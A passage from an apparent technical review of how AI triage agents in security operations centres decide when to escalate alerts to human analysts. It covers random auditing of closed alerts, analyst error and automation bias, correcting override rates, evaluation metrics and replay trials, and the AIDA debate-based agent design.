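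The last two matter most for learning. KL-PBD has analysts review cases at a confidence level only until its cautious estimate of accuracy there passes the highest threshold the queue can produce. If accuracy at that level later falls from 97% to 80% because attackers have found a convincing disguise, the agent will get no new answers that show the drop. The cautious estimate protects against bad luck in the early reviews, but it can't detect a change that comes after they stop. Ndichu and colleagues found the same gap in research on security alerts. They note that nobody has yet formalised an auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into filtering without the filters drifting or attackers gaining control of the blind spots.

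### Checking closed alerts at random

The practical remedy is to send analysts a random sample of the alerts the agent closes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) build this into the policy in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. Their algorithm scores each case by how likely help is to improve the result. The agent always asks for help when the score is above a threshold, and asks with a small fixed probability when it is below. The algorithm uses the answers from those below-threshold cases to adjust the threshold.

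When analysts check a random sample of the alerts the agent closed, their verdicts need weighting, because each checked closure stands for many unchecked ones. Suppose an agent sends 2,000 alerts to analysts, who change its verdict on 200. It closes another 10,000, and analysts check a random 5% of these and find three errors. Each checked closure represents 20, so the agent probably made about 60 errors among the alerts it closed, 57 of them still undiscovered. It therefore missed about 57 of the 260 cases that needed a person, or 22%. Without weighting, only three errors among closures would be counted against 200 among escalations, and the policy would look much better than it is.

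Kiyani and colleagues prove that their method keeps this missed share near a chosen target, without assuming that cases are independent or that their mix stays the same. The guarantee is loose when errors are rare, though. With a 5% check rate and 95% confidence, one term in the bound allows the missed share to exceed the target by ten percentage points until about 70,000 cases that needed help have arrived. But in tests on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and questions about tables, the missed share settled at the target. At the same missed share, policies that learned from the content of each case asked for help less often than the models did when deciding for themselves. The help came from datasets, tools or a stronger model, so the tests did not include the delay of waiting for a busy expert.

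### How many checks are enough?

The calculation used for clean precedents also gives the number of random checks needed to find a missed threat. If one in 500 closed alerts is a real threat, a centre needs to check 1,497 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, the checks take 499 hours. A centre that closes 100 alerts a day and checks 5% of them would need about ten months to finish.

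Even then the centre knows little about the rate. The 1,497 checks would find three threats on average, and a sample with exactly three is compatible with a rate anywhere from about one threat in 2,400 closures to one in 170.

At the earlier prices, each check costs 20 dollars and has a 0.2% chance of preventing a 2,000-dollar loss, so on its own it saves only 4 dollars on average. The checks are still valuable because the centre learns from them about the closures it didn't check. In the mail-forwarding example, a 5% sample would cover ten of the 200 alerts each month. It would have a 40% chance of including an attack in the first month and an 87% chance within four months. That is slow, since about 40 attacks would have arrived by then, but without any checks the mistake would last indefinitely.

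Weighting the sample towards risky closures helps analysts find more real threats. Suppose a centre has closed 100,000 alerts, including 200 real threats, and can check 1,000. A simple random sample would find two threats on average. The table shows what happens if the centre can pick out a tenth of its closures that contain most of the threats.

| | Higher-risk closures | All other closures |
|---|---|---|
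| Closed alerts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Real threats among them | 120 | 80 |
| Alerts checked | 500 | 500 |
| Threats found, on average | 6 | 0.4 |
| Closures each check represents | 20 | 180 |

With the weighted sample, analysts find three times as many threats for the same work, and multiplying each threat found by the number of closures it represents still gives the right total on average. If the centre only wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one threat, 249 checks in the higher-risk group would be enough.

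The group might include closures on vital machines, closures with few or conflicting precedents, and cases in which the agent's searches came back empty. It should also include cases that an attacker could easily imitate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* offers a useful test of how much effort an attacker would need to meet the condition that silences an alert. Among exclusions based on a file's path, 64% require no effort, because any program without special privileges can satisfy them by choosing the right filename.

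The other, low-risk closures still need some checks, because the centre may misjudge risk in the same way the agent does. If a type of alert has no chance of being checked after the agent closes it, the agent can't learn from its mistakes on those alerts, as was first the case with the forwarding alerts. Checking so few low-risk closures makes the estimate more variable, since each threat found among them adds 180 to the total.

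### Random checks in practice

Several security companies already review samples of their own work. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of all alerts the company's AI processes. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes choosing sample sizes with ISO 2859-1, a manufacturing standard that sets how many items to inspect from a batch, and Dropzone AI applies the same standard to its agent's investigations. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* reports that the company's centre takes larger samples when batches fail inspection and smaller ones when quality stays high, and eventually accepts some batches without inspecting them in detail.

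Batch inspection is a sensible way to catch common faults, such as an agent skipping a required search, but it is much weaker against rare missed attacks. If one closure in 500 is a threat, a sample of 125 closures will contain none 78% of the time, so a centre should expect runs of clean batches even while it is missing attacks. If it cut back its checks after such a run, analysts would again see too few of the cases the agent closes. A centre could relax its checks on the quality of investigations but keep a fixed minimum of random checks for missed threats. Those random checks would also provide the sample REFINE needs to decide when its instructions are out of date.

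Some teams outside security have similar practices. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams in 2025 and a survey of practitioners about 86 agents in pilot or full use. Interviewed teams that have a language model score each output send the low-confidence ones to experts and also check a random share of the high-confidence ones. The paper cites two teams for this practice, so how common it is remains unknown. One of them automates insurance approvals for clinicians, where the only other feedback is a later financial loss or a delayed approval. In the survey, 23 of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation relied on human review of some kind.

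### Who gets the analyst next?

Random checks and the cases the agent escalates both take up analysts' time. Setting aside fixed hours for random checks is simple, but Lykouris and Weng argue that it wastes capacity when the number of incoming cases fluctuates. Their content moderation algorithm sends a post to human reviewers to get a label when the classification of that type of post is still too uncertain. These posts go to the front of the queue, which never holds more than one of them at a time. A security centre could handle random checks the same way, so that they continue through a busy shift without crowding out urgent cases.

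The agents' questions also compete for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that each lack one piece of information and can all ask the same person. An agent can search records for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't need the answer. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

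Wang and colleagues found an exception to the advice that an agent should search before it asks. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask at once, because the person can answer while that work goes on. In one example, giving the agent one extra task raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and this was the best policy. A centre that judges its agents by how seldom they ask would therefore penalise them for asking when they should.

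The best order for the questions depends on all the cases that are waiting. Suppose investigation A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it. B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance of settling it. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, and it is the least urgent but only the person can settle it, the person should start with B, because A's search will probably succeed and leave time for C. The order of A and B changes when C is added, so a priority score calculated from each case alone can't produce both orders.

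Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the extra cost of each pair of tasks sharing a person, and use the total to choose the next action. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible policy and 18% to 31% less than simple rules such as always asking. It cost only 1.1% less than a policy that planned each task separately, but the difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks. In a trial with language-model agents on purchasing tasks, it had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tying with other methods in one. The trial had only ten sets of tasks per setting, and a script simulated the person.

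A small centre with a few agents could probably do without this refinement. The saving may be real for a large centre, but it depends on the assumption, also made by Saketos and colleagues, that every answer from the person is correct.

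## How reliable are analysts' past responses as a guide?

Real analysts get some answers wrong, and a centre stores the wrong answers alongside the right ones. L2DHF avoided this problem because its simulated analyst never made a mistake. Real analysts also disagree with one another, often cannot explain a correct decision, and tend to accept an AI agent's verdict that an alert is harmless. More reviews will average out random mistakes, but they won't remove a bias that all the analysts share.

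### Mistakes and disagreements on real alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own centre in Europe. Each analyst worked alone for 30 minutes with the usual tools and no AI, decided whether each case was a real threat, and wrote down why.

| Case | Correct verdict | Right | Wrong | No answer | Valid explanations |
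|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | Harmless | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Developers' outgoing connections | Harmless | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Threat | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | Harmless | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic | Harmless | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Threat | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). On the two real threats, they got 4 of 23 verdicts wrong (17%). In Bono's phishing trial, analysts working without the agent missed a similar share of ordinary malicious emails (18%) and called 35% of the harmless ones malicious.

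Even the classifications used to score the analysts are open to dispute. Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows connectivity checks as harmless, but in a footnote they call the same case a true alarm because the machine should never have sent them. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

Analysts may do better in daily work, where they can spend more than five minutes on a case and ask a colleague. Moosmann and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 answers right. The researchers also chose their six cases for variety, so 83% is not an estimate for a whole queue.

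Two analysts picked at random from the 12 would have disagreed 41% of the time on the alert about the attacker's server, and about 22% of the time across all six cases. The precedent that a centre stores therefore depends partly on who was on shift. Written procedures may not resolve these disagreements. Thurner and colleagues cite research that found many response playbooks unclear, especially for less experienced staff.

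The study offers little evidence that giving more weight to senior or confident analysts would solve this. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, and one of the three lowest scorers finished in 18 minutes with high confidence. Twelve people are too few to rule out a benefit from experience, but a centre should check its own records before building seniority into the weights.

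### Right verdicts without a usable reason

When analysts reached the correct verdict, Moosmann and colleagues judged only 39% of their explanations valid. For example, eleven analysts called the developers' connections harmless, but only one explained why, and some said that the traffic felt normal. In other cases, analysts repeated the name of the alert or copied the SIEM's output. They often complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of machines.

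The researchers acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and worded it badly, but a future agent has only the words to learn from. A firewall rule allowed this traffic from the developers' part of the network. A note that reads "normal activity" omits that condition, so an agent relying on it could also dismiss the same connections from the payroll server.

Poor explanations from analysts harm some methods more than others. A vague note doesn't affect an override rate, which is calculated from verdicts alone. But a system that turns analysts' explanations into lessons, as Microsoft's does, can learn a wrong rule from a correct decision if the explanation is poor.

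### How a displayed verdict changes the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Analysts can overlook an attack in the same way when an agent labels it harmless.

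Bono's trial provides the best evidence from security. Bono planted one attack in each analyst's queue that the agent wrongly called "not malicious", with a plausible justification attached. Analysts with the agent missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% for those without it. The two groups had 56 and 52 analysts.

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press report, claims that analysts told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those working unaided. The claim probably comes from this trial, where the ratio was 2.7. With only one planted email per analyst, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 59%.

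The analysts had some reason to accept the verdicts, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Correct verdicts also helped them clear harmless emails, raising the share they cleared from 65% to 86%. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. The bias therefore appeared where it could do a centre the most harm, on the "not malicious" verdicts that an agent might later issue without review.

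Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, suggest that acceptance also depends on early experience. In their simulated centre, participants who saw a run of correct recommendations began to accept them almost automatically, while those who met early errors kept overruling the system after it had improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded advice more readily. The evidence is rather weak. Some participants were not professional analysts, and the paper states that everyone saw the same sequence of alerts, which makes it hard to see how only some met early errors. If the pattern is real, an agreement recorded in an agent's first week is better evidence than one from after months of good performance.

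Analysts may be less exposed when they ask the questions themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about commands, usually what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. The analysts mostly used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose staff worked on the study, describes this as a preference for evidence and context.

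The setting allowed little else, because the model had no access to the centre's systems and analysts could not give it confidential data. It therefore lacked the information to judge most alerts. The study shows how analysts use a tool that explains things, which is quite different from how they react to an agent that has already reached a verdict.

### ContextBuddy's simulated analysts

A suggestion can lead to a worse decision even if it contains no verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to examine, such as packet counts or message content. The assistant learned from past investigations by simulated analysts, which were reinforcement-learning agents working on two public network-traffic datasets.

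Each simulated analyst reached its own verdict, then added the suggested information and switched to the new verdict if its confidence rose. Overall accuracy improved on both datasets, but in about 15 cases the analysts abandoned a correct verdict for a wrong one. Eleven of these changes caused false alarms about harmless events, and four caused the analysts to miss attacks they had initially detected.

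The result shows that extra information can raise confidence in the wrong answer, so a centre should not treat a reviewer's growing confidence as proof that the review went well. The result is not evidence of automation bias in people, because these programs followed a fixed rule.

The researchers also tested the assistant on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 87% when they saw only the suggested information, but was 65% again when they could switch between the suggested information and everything else. That condition always came last, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Experienced analysts might also handle the choice better.

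### What analysts kept from an agent in a working centre

Banstola and colleagues did fieldwork at a university centre, where they studied in detail 108 tickets on which six analysts had used the agent. The analysts reused the agent's text on more than 90% of these tickets but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%).

The published counts imply the following pattern.

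| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | None |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 harmless, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 harmless, 1 uncertain |

Analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's verdicts of "harmless". If the analysts had made no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate for these verdicts would be 7.6%. But they saw the agent's report before deciding, and Banstola and colleagues warn that the analysts were not independent judges of its accuracy. If they caught only 54% of wrong "harmless" verdicts, as in Bono's trial, the bound would be about 14%.

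The analysts questioned at least some of the agent's output. One caught an invented domain name by asking the agent where it had come from. The analysts hardly used the agent until the researchers added screenshots of the original lookup pages, which let them check its evidence quickly. By the last two weeks, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This reliance may be justified, but the study did not measure whether the analyst's checking changed as the reliance grew.

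The analysts also changed the agent's behaviour, mainly by writing their own standing instructions, which they used on 55 tickets. They seldom corrected it during a case, sending follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. Under the analysts' instructions, the agent's draft had a median text match of 98% with the closing report, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The drafts may have become more accurate, or may only have matched each analyst's preferred layout more closely.

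On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated doubt before filing the report. If the centre later used those reports as precedents, they would not show that the agent had been unsure. The centre therefore has to store the agent's original verdict and confidence separately from the report the analyst signs.

### When disagreement reflects a local standard

Some overrides reflect a centre's policy more than a fault in the agent. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from the same rule, which flags the use of a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Students at the university routinely set up such connections, but a bank might investigate every one.

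In seven cases, the agent and the analysts directly disagreed about whether activity was malicious or harmless. One was a clear error by the agent, and Banstola and colleagues considered the other six judgement calls. In four of those six, someone outside the network had sent traffic that matched a known attack, and the firewall had already dropped it. The agent reported a malicious attempt, but the analysts saw nothing left to do.

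An agent should learn standards like these, even if another centre would decide differently. Chen and colleagues designed REFINE partly because triage criteria change over time. They also cite interviews that revealed disagreements between managers and analysts, so closed tickets may not reflect the standard that the centre's managers think they have set.

Local standards don't justify every disagreement between analysts, however. One of the weakest performers in the study by Moosmann and colleagues wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", which is much the same argument that the university's analysts made. That argument is reasonable when the firewall has dropped an incoming probe, but not when it has blocked an outgoing connection to an attacker's server, because the infected machine is still inside the network.

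To check whether a disagreement between analysts is meaningful, a security operations centre can ask them to name the fact or rule behind their decisions. If they can, the centre can decide which standard it wants and write it down. If they can't, or if the same analyst decides an identical case differently a month later, the disagreement is probably noise, which an escalation policy shouldn't learn.

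### How a wrong click becomes a precedent

Suppose the remote-control tool runs on the payroll server again. The override rate for such a case was 20% in the earlier example, so the agent labels the activity harmless but sends it to an analyst. The busy analyst reads a tidy summary and accepts the verdict with one click, as Elastic's analysts can, and the software records the click as agreement.

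That agreement has a weight of 1 because the machine is the same, so the override rate falls from 1/5 to 1/6, or 17%. After five such clicks, it is 10%. An agent that defers only above 10% then closes payroll alerts by itself, so no analyst sees the next one. The earlier clicks may also make each new mistake more likely if the agent's summary mentions that analysts agreed before.

Suppose analysts review 1,000 alerts that the agent judged harmless, and 100 of those verdicts are wrong. If analysts catch 70% of the errors, they overrule the agent 70 times. The recorded error rate is then 7% instead of 10%, because the other 30 errors are recorded as agreements. With the catch rates from Bono's trial, the recorded rate would be 8.3% if analysts worked unaided and 5.4% if they saw the agent's verdict first.

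The 7% rate is the right figure for the break-even rule, because these analysts' reviews would prevent only 70 errors in 1,000 alerts, so an average review is worth 7% of the cost of an error. It is too low for a limit on missed threats, because closing all 1,000 alerts automatically would let through 100 errors. The recorded rate also falls if analysts become careless, which makes reviews look less worthwhile. Careless reviews are worth less, but the sensible response is to improve them before giving the agent more freedom.

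Analysts can also overrule correct verdicts. If they do so for 5% of the 900 correct ones, they add 45 overrides, and the recorded rate rises to 11.5%. In general,

r = c × p + f × (1 − p),

where r is the recorded override rate, p the agent's true error rate, c the share of errors that analysts catch, and f the share of correct verdicts that they wrongly overrule. A centre that knows c and f can recover the true rate:

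p = (r − f) / (c − f).

In the example, that is (11.5% − 5%) / (70% − 5%), or 10%.

When the agent's errors are rare, analysts' wrong overrides can outnumber their right ones. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 14% of its correct "not malicious" verdicts. If 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, the recorded override rate would be about 16%, and five out of six overrides would be mistakes. An agent that learned from those overrides would defer far too often. Analysts' errors can make a policy defer too often or too rarely, and the override rate alone doesn't show which.

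### Repairing the record

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have analysts record a verdict before they see the agent's. Bono's results suggest that this would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. *LLMs in the SOC* also notes that delaying AI advice can lead people to underuse it.

A centre could get much of the benefit by initially hiding the agent's verdict on a random sample of cases. The analyst would decide, then see the verdict and could revise the decision. The software would store both answers. Comparing override rates with and without the displayed verdict would show how strongly the verdict sways analysts. Estimating c and f would also require a senior analyst to establish the correct answers for some cases.

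Bono instead concludes from the trial that the agent should close emails it judges "not malicious", because analysts usually agree with those verdicts and asking them to review the emails brings little benefit. This is a fair argument against routine reviews in which the analyst sees the verdict first, but it is much weaker against a small number of blind reviews, which could reveal attacks that the agent and a hurried analyst would both miss.

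Second reviews deal better with individual mistakes and disagreement. A single analyst had a 25% chance of misjudging the alert about the attacker's server. Two analysts chosen at random from the same group would both have been wrong only 4.5% of the time, and would have disagreed 41% of the time, when a third could settle the matter. The second analyst has to decide without seeing the first verdict, or the two answers will share a bias. A second review at least doubles the work, so it makes most sense for cases whose verdicts will be used to close many later alerts.

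Recorded reasons help only if someone can check them. Free-text notes would have preserved many of the vague explanations that Moosmann and colleagues collected, so a better form would ask for a specific fact, such as the machine's role, an approved change or an agreement with another team. Eight of the 12 analysts correctly explained the vulnerability scan, where the database of machines identified the scanner. The form should also accept "I don't know", since people may make up a reason if the field is required. Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular practice in explaining decisions and periodic reviews of difficult alerts.

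Each entry should also record how much work the analyst put into it. A centre could give a full investigation a weight of 1 and a one-click approval a weight of 0.1. It would then take 50 mistaken one-click approvals, instead of five, to bring the payroll override rate down to 10%. Some quick approvals will be given too little weight, because an experienced analyst may recognise a familiar backup job in seconds, but the only effect is that the agent keeps asking for longer.

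Centres also need to let analysts correct a verdict when a later investigation shows that a closure was wrong. The record should keep the original verdict, along with the date of the change and the reason for it. The software can then recalculate the override rate immediately, but someone needs to retest any written rule based on the entry, and the mistake will remain in a trained model until someone retrains it. The analyst should also look for similar closures, since one wrong precedent may have led to several more.

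All analysts could add ordinary verdicts to the feedback the agent learns from, while only a few experienced people approve lasting exceptions. The agent should never add agreements on its own, and the record should label any notes written by software. Restricting and logging changes would also make it harder for someone to corrupt the feedback so that the agent ignores an attack.

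## How are escalation policies tested, and how well do they do?

Even with careful records of analysts' decisions, a centre still has to check whether the policy it builds on them sends the right alerts to people. Many studies report accuracy, the share of alerts a policy handles correctly. But accuracy weights a missed attack and a needless hand-over equally, so a dangerous policy can score as well as a safe one.

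### Two policies with equal accuracy

Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real threats. The table compares two invented policies, assuming that each review takes 20 minutes and using the earlier costs of $20 per review and $2,000 per missed threat.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats sent to analysts | 40 | 98 |
| Threats closed | 60 | 2 |
| Harmless alerts sent to analysts | 10 | 68 |
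| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 40% | 98% |
| Threats among closed alerts | 0.60% | 0.02% |
| Coverage | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Analyst time | 17 hours | 55 hours |
| Total cost | $121,000 | $7,320 |

Both policies make 70 mistakes. Policy A saves analysts 39 hours but lets 58 more attacks through.

The share of attacks among closed alerts shows how far a centre can trust a closure. Tsegai and colleagues report that 99.3% of the alerts their agent AIDA closed were harmless, so 0.7% were attacks. The share of attacks also falls when attacks are rarer, so a test should report recall too.

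Evaluations should also report recall by severity and type of attack. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning attacks that dominated its test, but only one of the other five, missing all three scans for open network services and one of two attempts to gain administrator rights. Five cases are too few to estimate recall for those types, but the 97% average hides these misses.

Coverage is a rough guide to workload because some reviews take much longer than others. A test should count analysts' minutes, including time spent on random checks and on reading the agent's report. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring the ratio of manual investigation time to AI-assisted investigation time. The AI-assisted time includes waiting for the model, verifying its output, switching between tools and finishing what it left undone. A ratio below one means the investigation takes longer with AI than without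 it.

Waiting time can grow much faster than workload. If λ escalations arrive per hour and one analyst can review μ per hour, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ).

If an analyst can review three alerts an hour and receives two, alerts wait an average of 40 minutes before review begins. If 2.7 arrive per hour, the average wait is three hours, so a 35% increase in escalations makes the wait four and a half times as long. These figures come from a formula that assumes arrivals and review times vary at random, but real queues also lengthen sharply as analysts approach their limit.

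Total cost puts these measures together:

total cost = E × missed threats + R × reviews + W × hours waited,

where W is the cost of one hour's delay, like the waiting penalty in the model by Saketos and colleagues. A single W is too simple for security, since an hour's delay matters far more for an active intrusion than for a harmless login.

### How to draw and read an error-coverage curve

A curve can show how a policy with an adjustable threshold performs at every setting. To draw one, a centre runs the agent on cases with known answers and sorts them from least to most doubtful. It then calculates the agent's error rate on the first 10% of cases, the first 20%, and so on, and plots these rates against coverage, the share of cases the agent would decide itself.

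The earlier example of 1,000 alerts, in which the agent's chance of error ranged from 0.1% to 30%, gives four points on such a curve.

| Coverage | Error rate, most doubtful cases deferred | Error rate, random deferral | Error rate, perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.70% | 0% |
| 95% | 0.21% | 0.70% | 0% |
| 99% | 0.40% | 0.70% | 0% |
| 100% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.70% |

A centre that tolerates an error rate of 0.25% would choose the highest coverage at which the curve stays below that level, which is a little over 95%. If the curve is as flat as the one for random deferral, the agent's doubt does not help predict its errors. The left end of a curve is usually unreliable because it depends on very few mistakes. In this example, fewer than one error is expected in the first 800 alerts.

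For security alerts, the vertical axis should show the share of all real threats that the agent closes. Otherwise, harmless alerts largely determine the curve, and an agent can appear to perform well just by ranking its false alarms well.

The curve also leaves out what happens after deferral. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats human review as part of the policy under test, so the reviewer's mistakes count too. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model deferred to a larger one. The small model alone answered 92.7% of 1,218 questions correctly. Deferring its least confident 10% raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but deferring half lowered it to 87.7%, because the larger model was right only 87.5% of the time. Deferring routine alerts to an analyst who is less reliable on them than the agent would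 also lower accuracy.

*System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that could pass questions to a slower model that reasoned at length. For the two most accurate untrained fast models, using confidence to choose which questions to defer worked no better than choosing at random. A specially trained model's confidence was informative, but deferral never improved accuracy because the slower model was weaker. A test therefore has to compare a policy with both random deferral and no deferral.

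### What a sound test includes

An escalation policy should be trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. Mixing the dates lets it train on information from after the test cases, which inflates its score. Ndichu and colleagues suggest training on the first 70% of the period, testing on the last 30%, and reporting how performance declines over time. All alerts from one incident should stay on the same side of the split, because a policy can score well on near-copies of its training alerts by memorizing them.

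The test should include some types of attack the policy has never seen, like the web attacks that Kisielewicz and colleagues held back. A centre can also ask its red team to carry out harmless versions of rare attacks, which gives it known threats to test on without waiting for real ones.

The test should also set a realistic limit on analysts' time. Ndichu and colleagues recommend evaluating only as many of the top-ranked alerts as analysts can handle in a day. For policies that close alerts, they suggest fixing the share of threats missed, for example at 2%, and measuring how much shorter the queue becomes.

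A learned policy should be compared with simple alternatives that get the same analyst hours. Sending every alert to analysts shows what happens without automation, including how long the queue gets. A fixed confidence threshold shows whether a learned policy adds anything to the agent's own score. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, a learned deferral rule did not detectably beat plain confidence at any deferral rate. A third alternative closes an alert whenever nearly all past alerts from the same detection rule were harmless.

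*CT0* (2026) describes a language model for cybersecurity and compares its ranking of alert groups with a simple baseline. The researchers replayed 1.59 million alerts in 47,064 groups and allowed analysts to review about a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the attack-linked groups for review, while ranking groups only by their number of alerts kept 42.4%. Random selection would have kept about 25%, so the model's ranking was much worse than chance. The model was given little more than the alert's signature and a rough count, so this result is weak evidence about agents that can search logs.

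Finally, reviewers should judge the alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. They need a mixture of escalated and closed alerts in random order, because a folder labelled "closed by the agent" would reveal the verdict. They also need enough time to investigate.

### Replay, silent running and live trials

In a replay, the agent investigates old cases as if they had just arrived. Replays take few resources and are repeatable, and every policy faces the same alerts. The agent must not see anything that analysts learned later, such as closing notes or an updated reputation for an address. Replays work best with known attacks, because old tickets contain analysts' mistakes and don't cover alerts that nobody opened. Replays also can't show how a policy would change analysts' behaviour or the rest of the queue.

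In silent running, the agent works on live alerts but nobody sees its verdicts, and analysts work as usual. The centre can check whether the agent copes with current data, missing logs and busy hours. The centre also gets analysts' answers on alerts that the agent would have closed. It would not get these answers after deployment, and the agent can't influence them. But the centre can't learn from silent running whether analysts would trust the agent too much, or whether a shorter queue would make them more careful.

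In a live trial, a security centre might randomly assign alerts or whole shifts to be handled with or without the policy, then compare the time analysts spend, how long alerts wait and what analysts decide. Missed attacks are much harder to compare because attacks are rare. By the usual statistical standards, telling a recall of 97% from one of 90% takes about 190 real attacks in each group. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the trial would need 3.8 million alerts, or about ten years of alerts at a centre that receives 1,000 a day.

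Researchers can avoid this delay by giving analysts prepared cases with known answers, as Bono did with phishing emails. Ndichu and colleagues describe a Microsoft trial in which 149 novice analysts worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with its Security Copilot assistant. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had the assistant. Trials like these measure people's performance well, but they don't reproduce the queue of waiting cases that analysts face at work.

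A centre could use all three methods in sequence, first rejecting weak policies by replay, then running the best one silently, and finally letting it close a few low-risk kinds of alert while analysts check a random sample.

### Why triage agents miss attacks, and how AIDA changes the process

In an October 2026 study, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company through a working SIEM. They tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. Each agent received one alert and had to find the surrounding evidence itself.

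The simplest design, which ran up to three searches and answered in one pass, did best but still missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. The worst design, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

At least one of the five designs escalated 199 of the attacks, so the evidence needed to catch an attack was usually available. This suggests deferring to an analyst when the designs disagree. If a centre had sent analysts every alert that any design escalated, it would have missed 26 attacks, compared with 91 for the best single design. Analysts would have reviewed 342 alerts instead of 135, which is worthwhile at the prices given earlier.

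AIDA instead divides each investigation among four parts. A Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict with its evidence. An Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each found something, found nothing or failed. An Adversary then challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. Finally, a Judge decides or orders another round, up to three. The Judge can close an alert only with evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search, and can escalate one only with concrete signs of an attack.

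In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, and the Strategist classified this as an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It made about twice as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one, whereas the other designs made roughly equal numbers in both cases. An investigation took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with 2 cents for the simplest design.

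The researchers also removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 alerts, including 54 attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the costs cover missed attacks and reviews at the prices given earlier.

| Version | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 | $9,100 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 | $7,200 |
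| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 | $5,120 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 | $9,020 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come from better evidence gathering, while the debate mainly removes false alarms. This is consistent with the full test, in which the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated.

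The full system has the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. But when a missed attack counts 100 times as much as a review, the version without the Adversary does best, so the choice of measure can change which version ranks first. The versions differ by only one or two missed attacks, which is too few to tell which is safest.

Results also depend heavily on the model. With the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA got the same counts as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it missed more than 90% of the attacks.

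The researchers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated company. They then tested AIDA, unchanged, on another company's data, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attacks and escalated two harmless alerts. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attacks, its true recall could be as low as 78%. Both companies come from the same family of simulations, and no analysts took part.

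### SIABench's incidents and alerts

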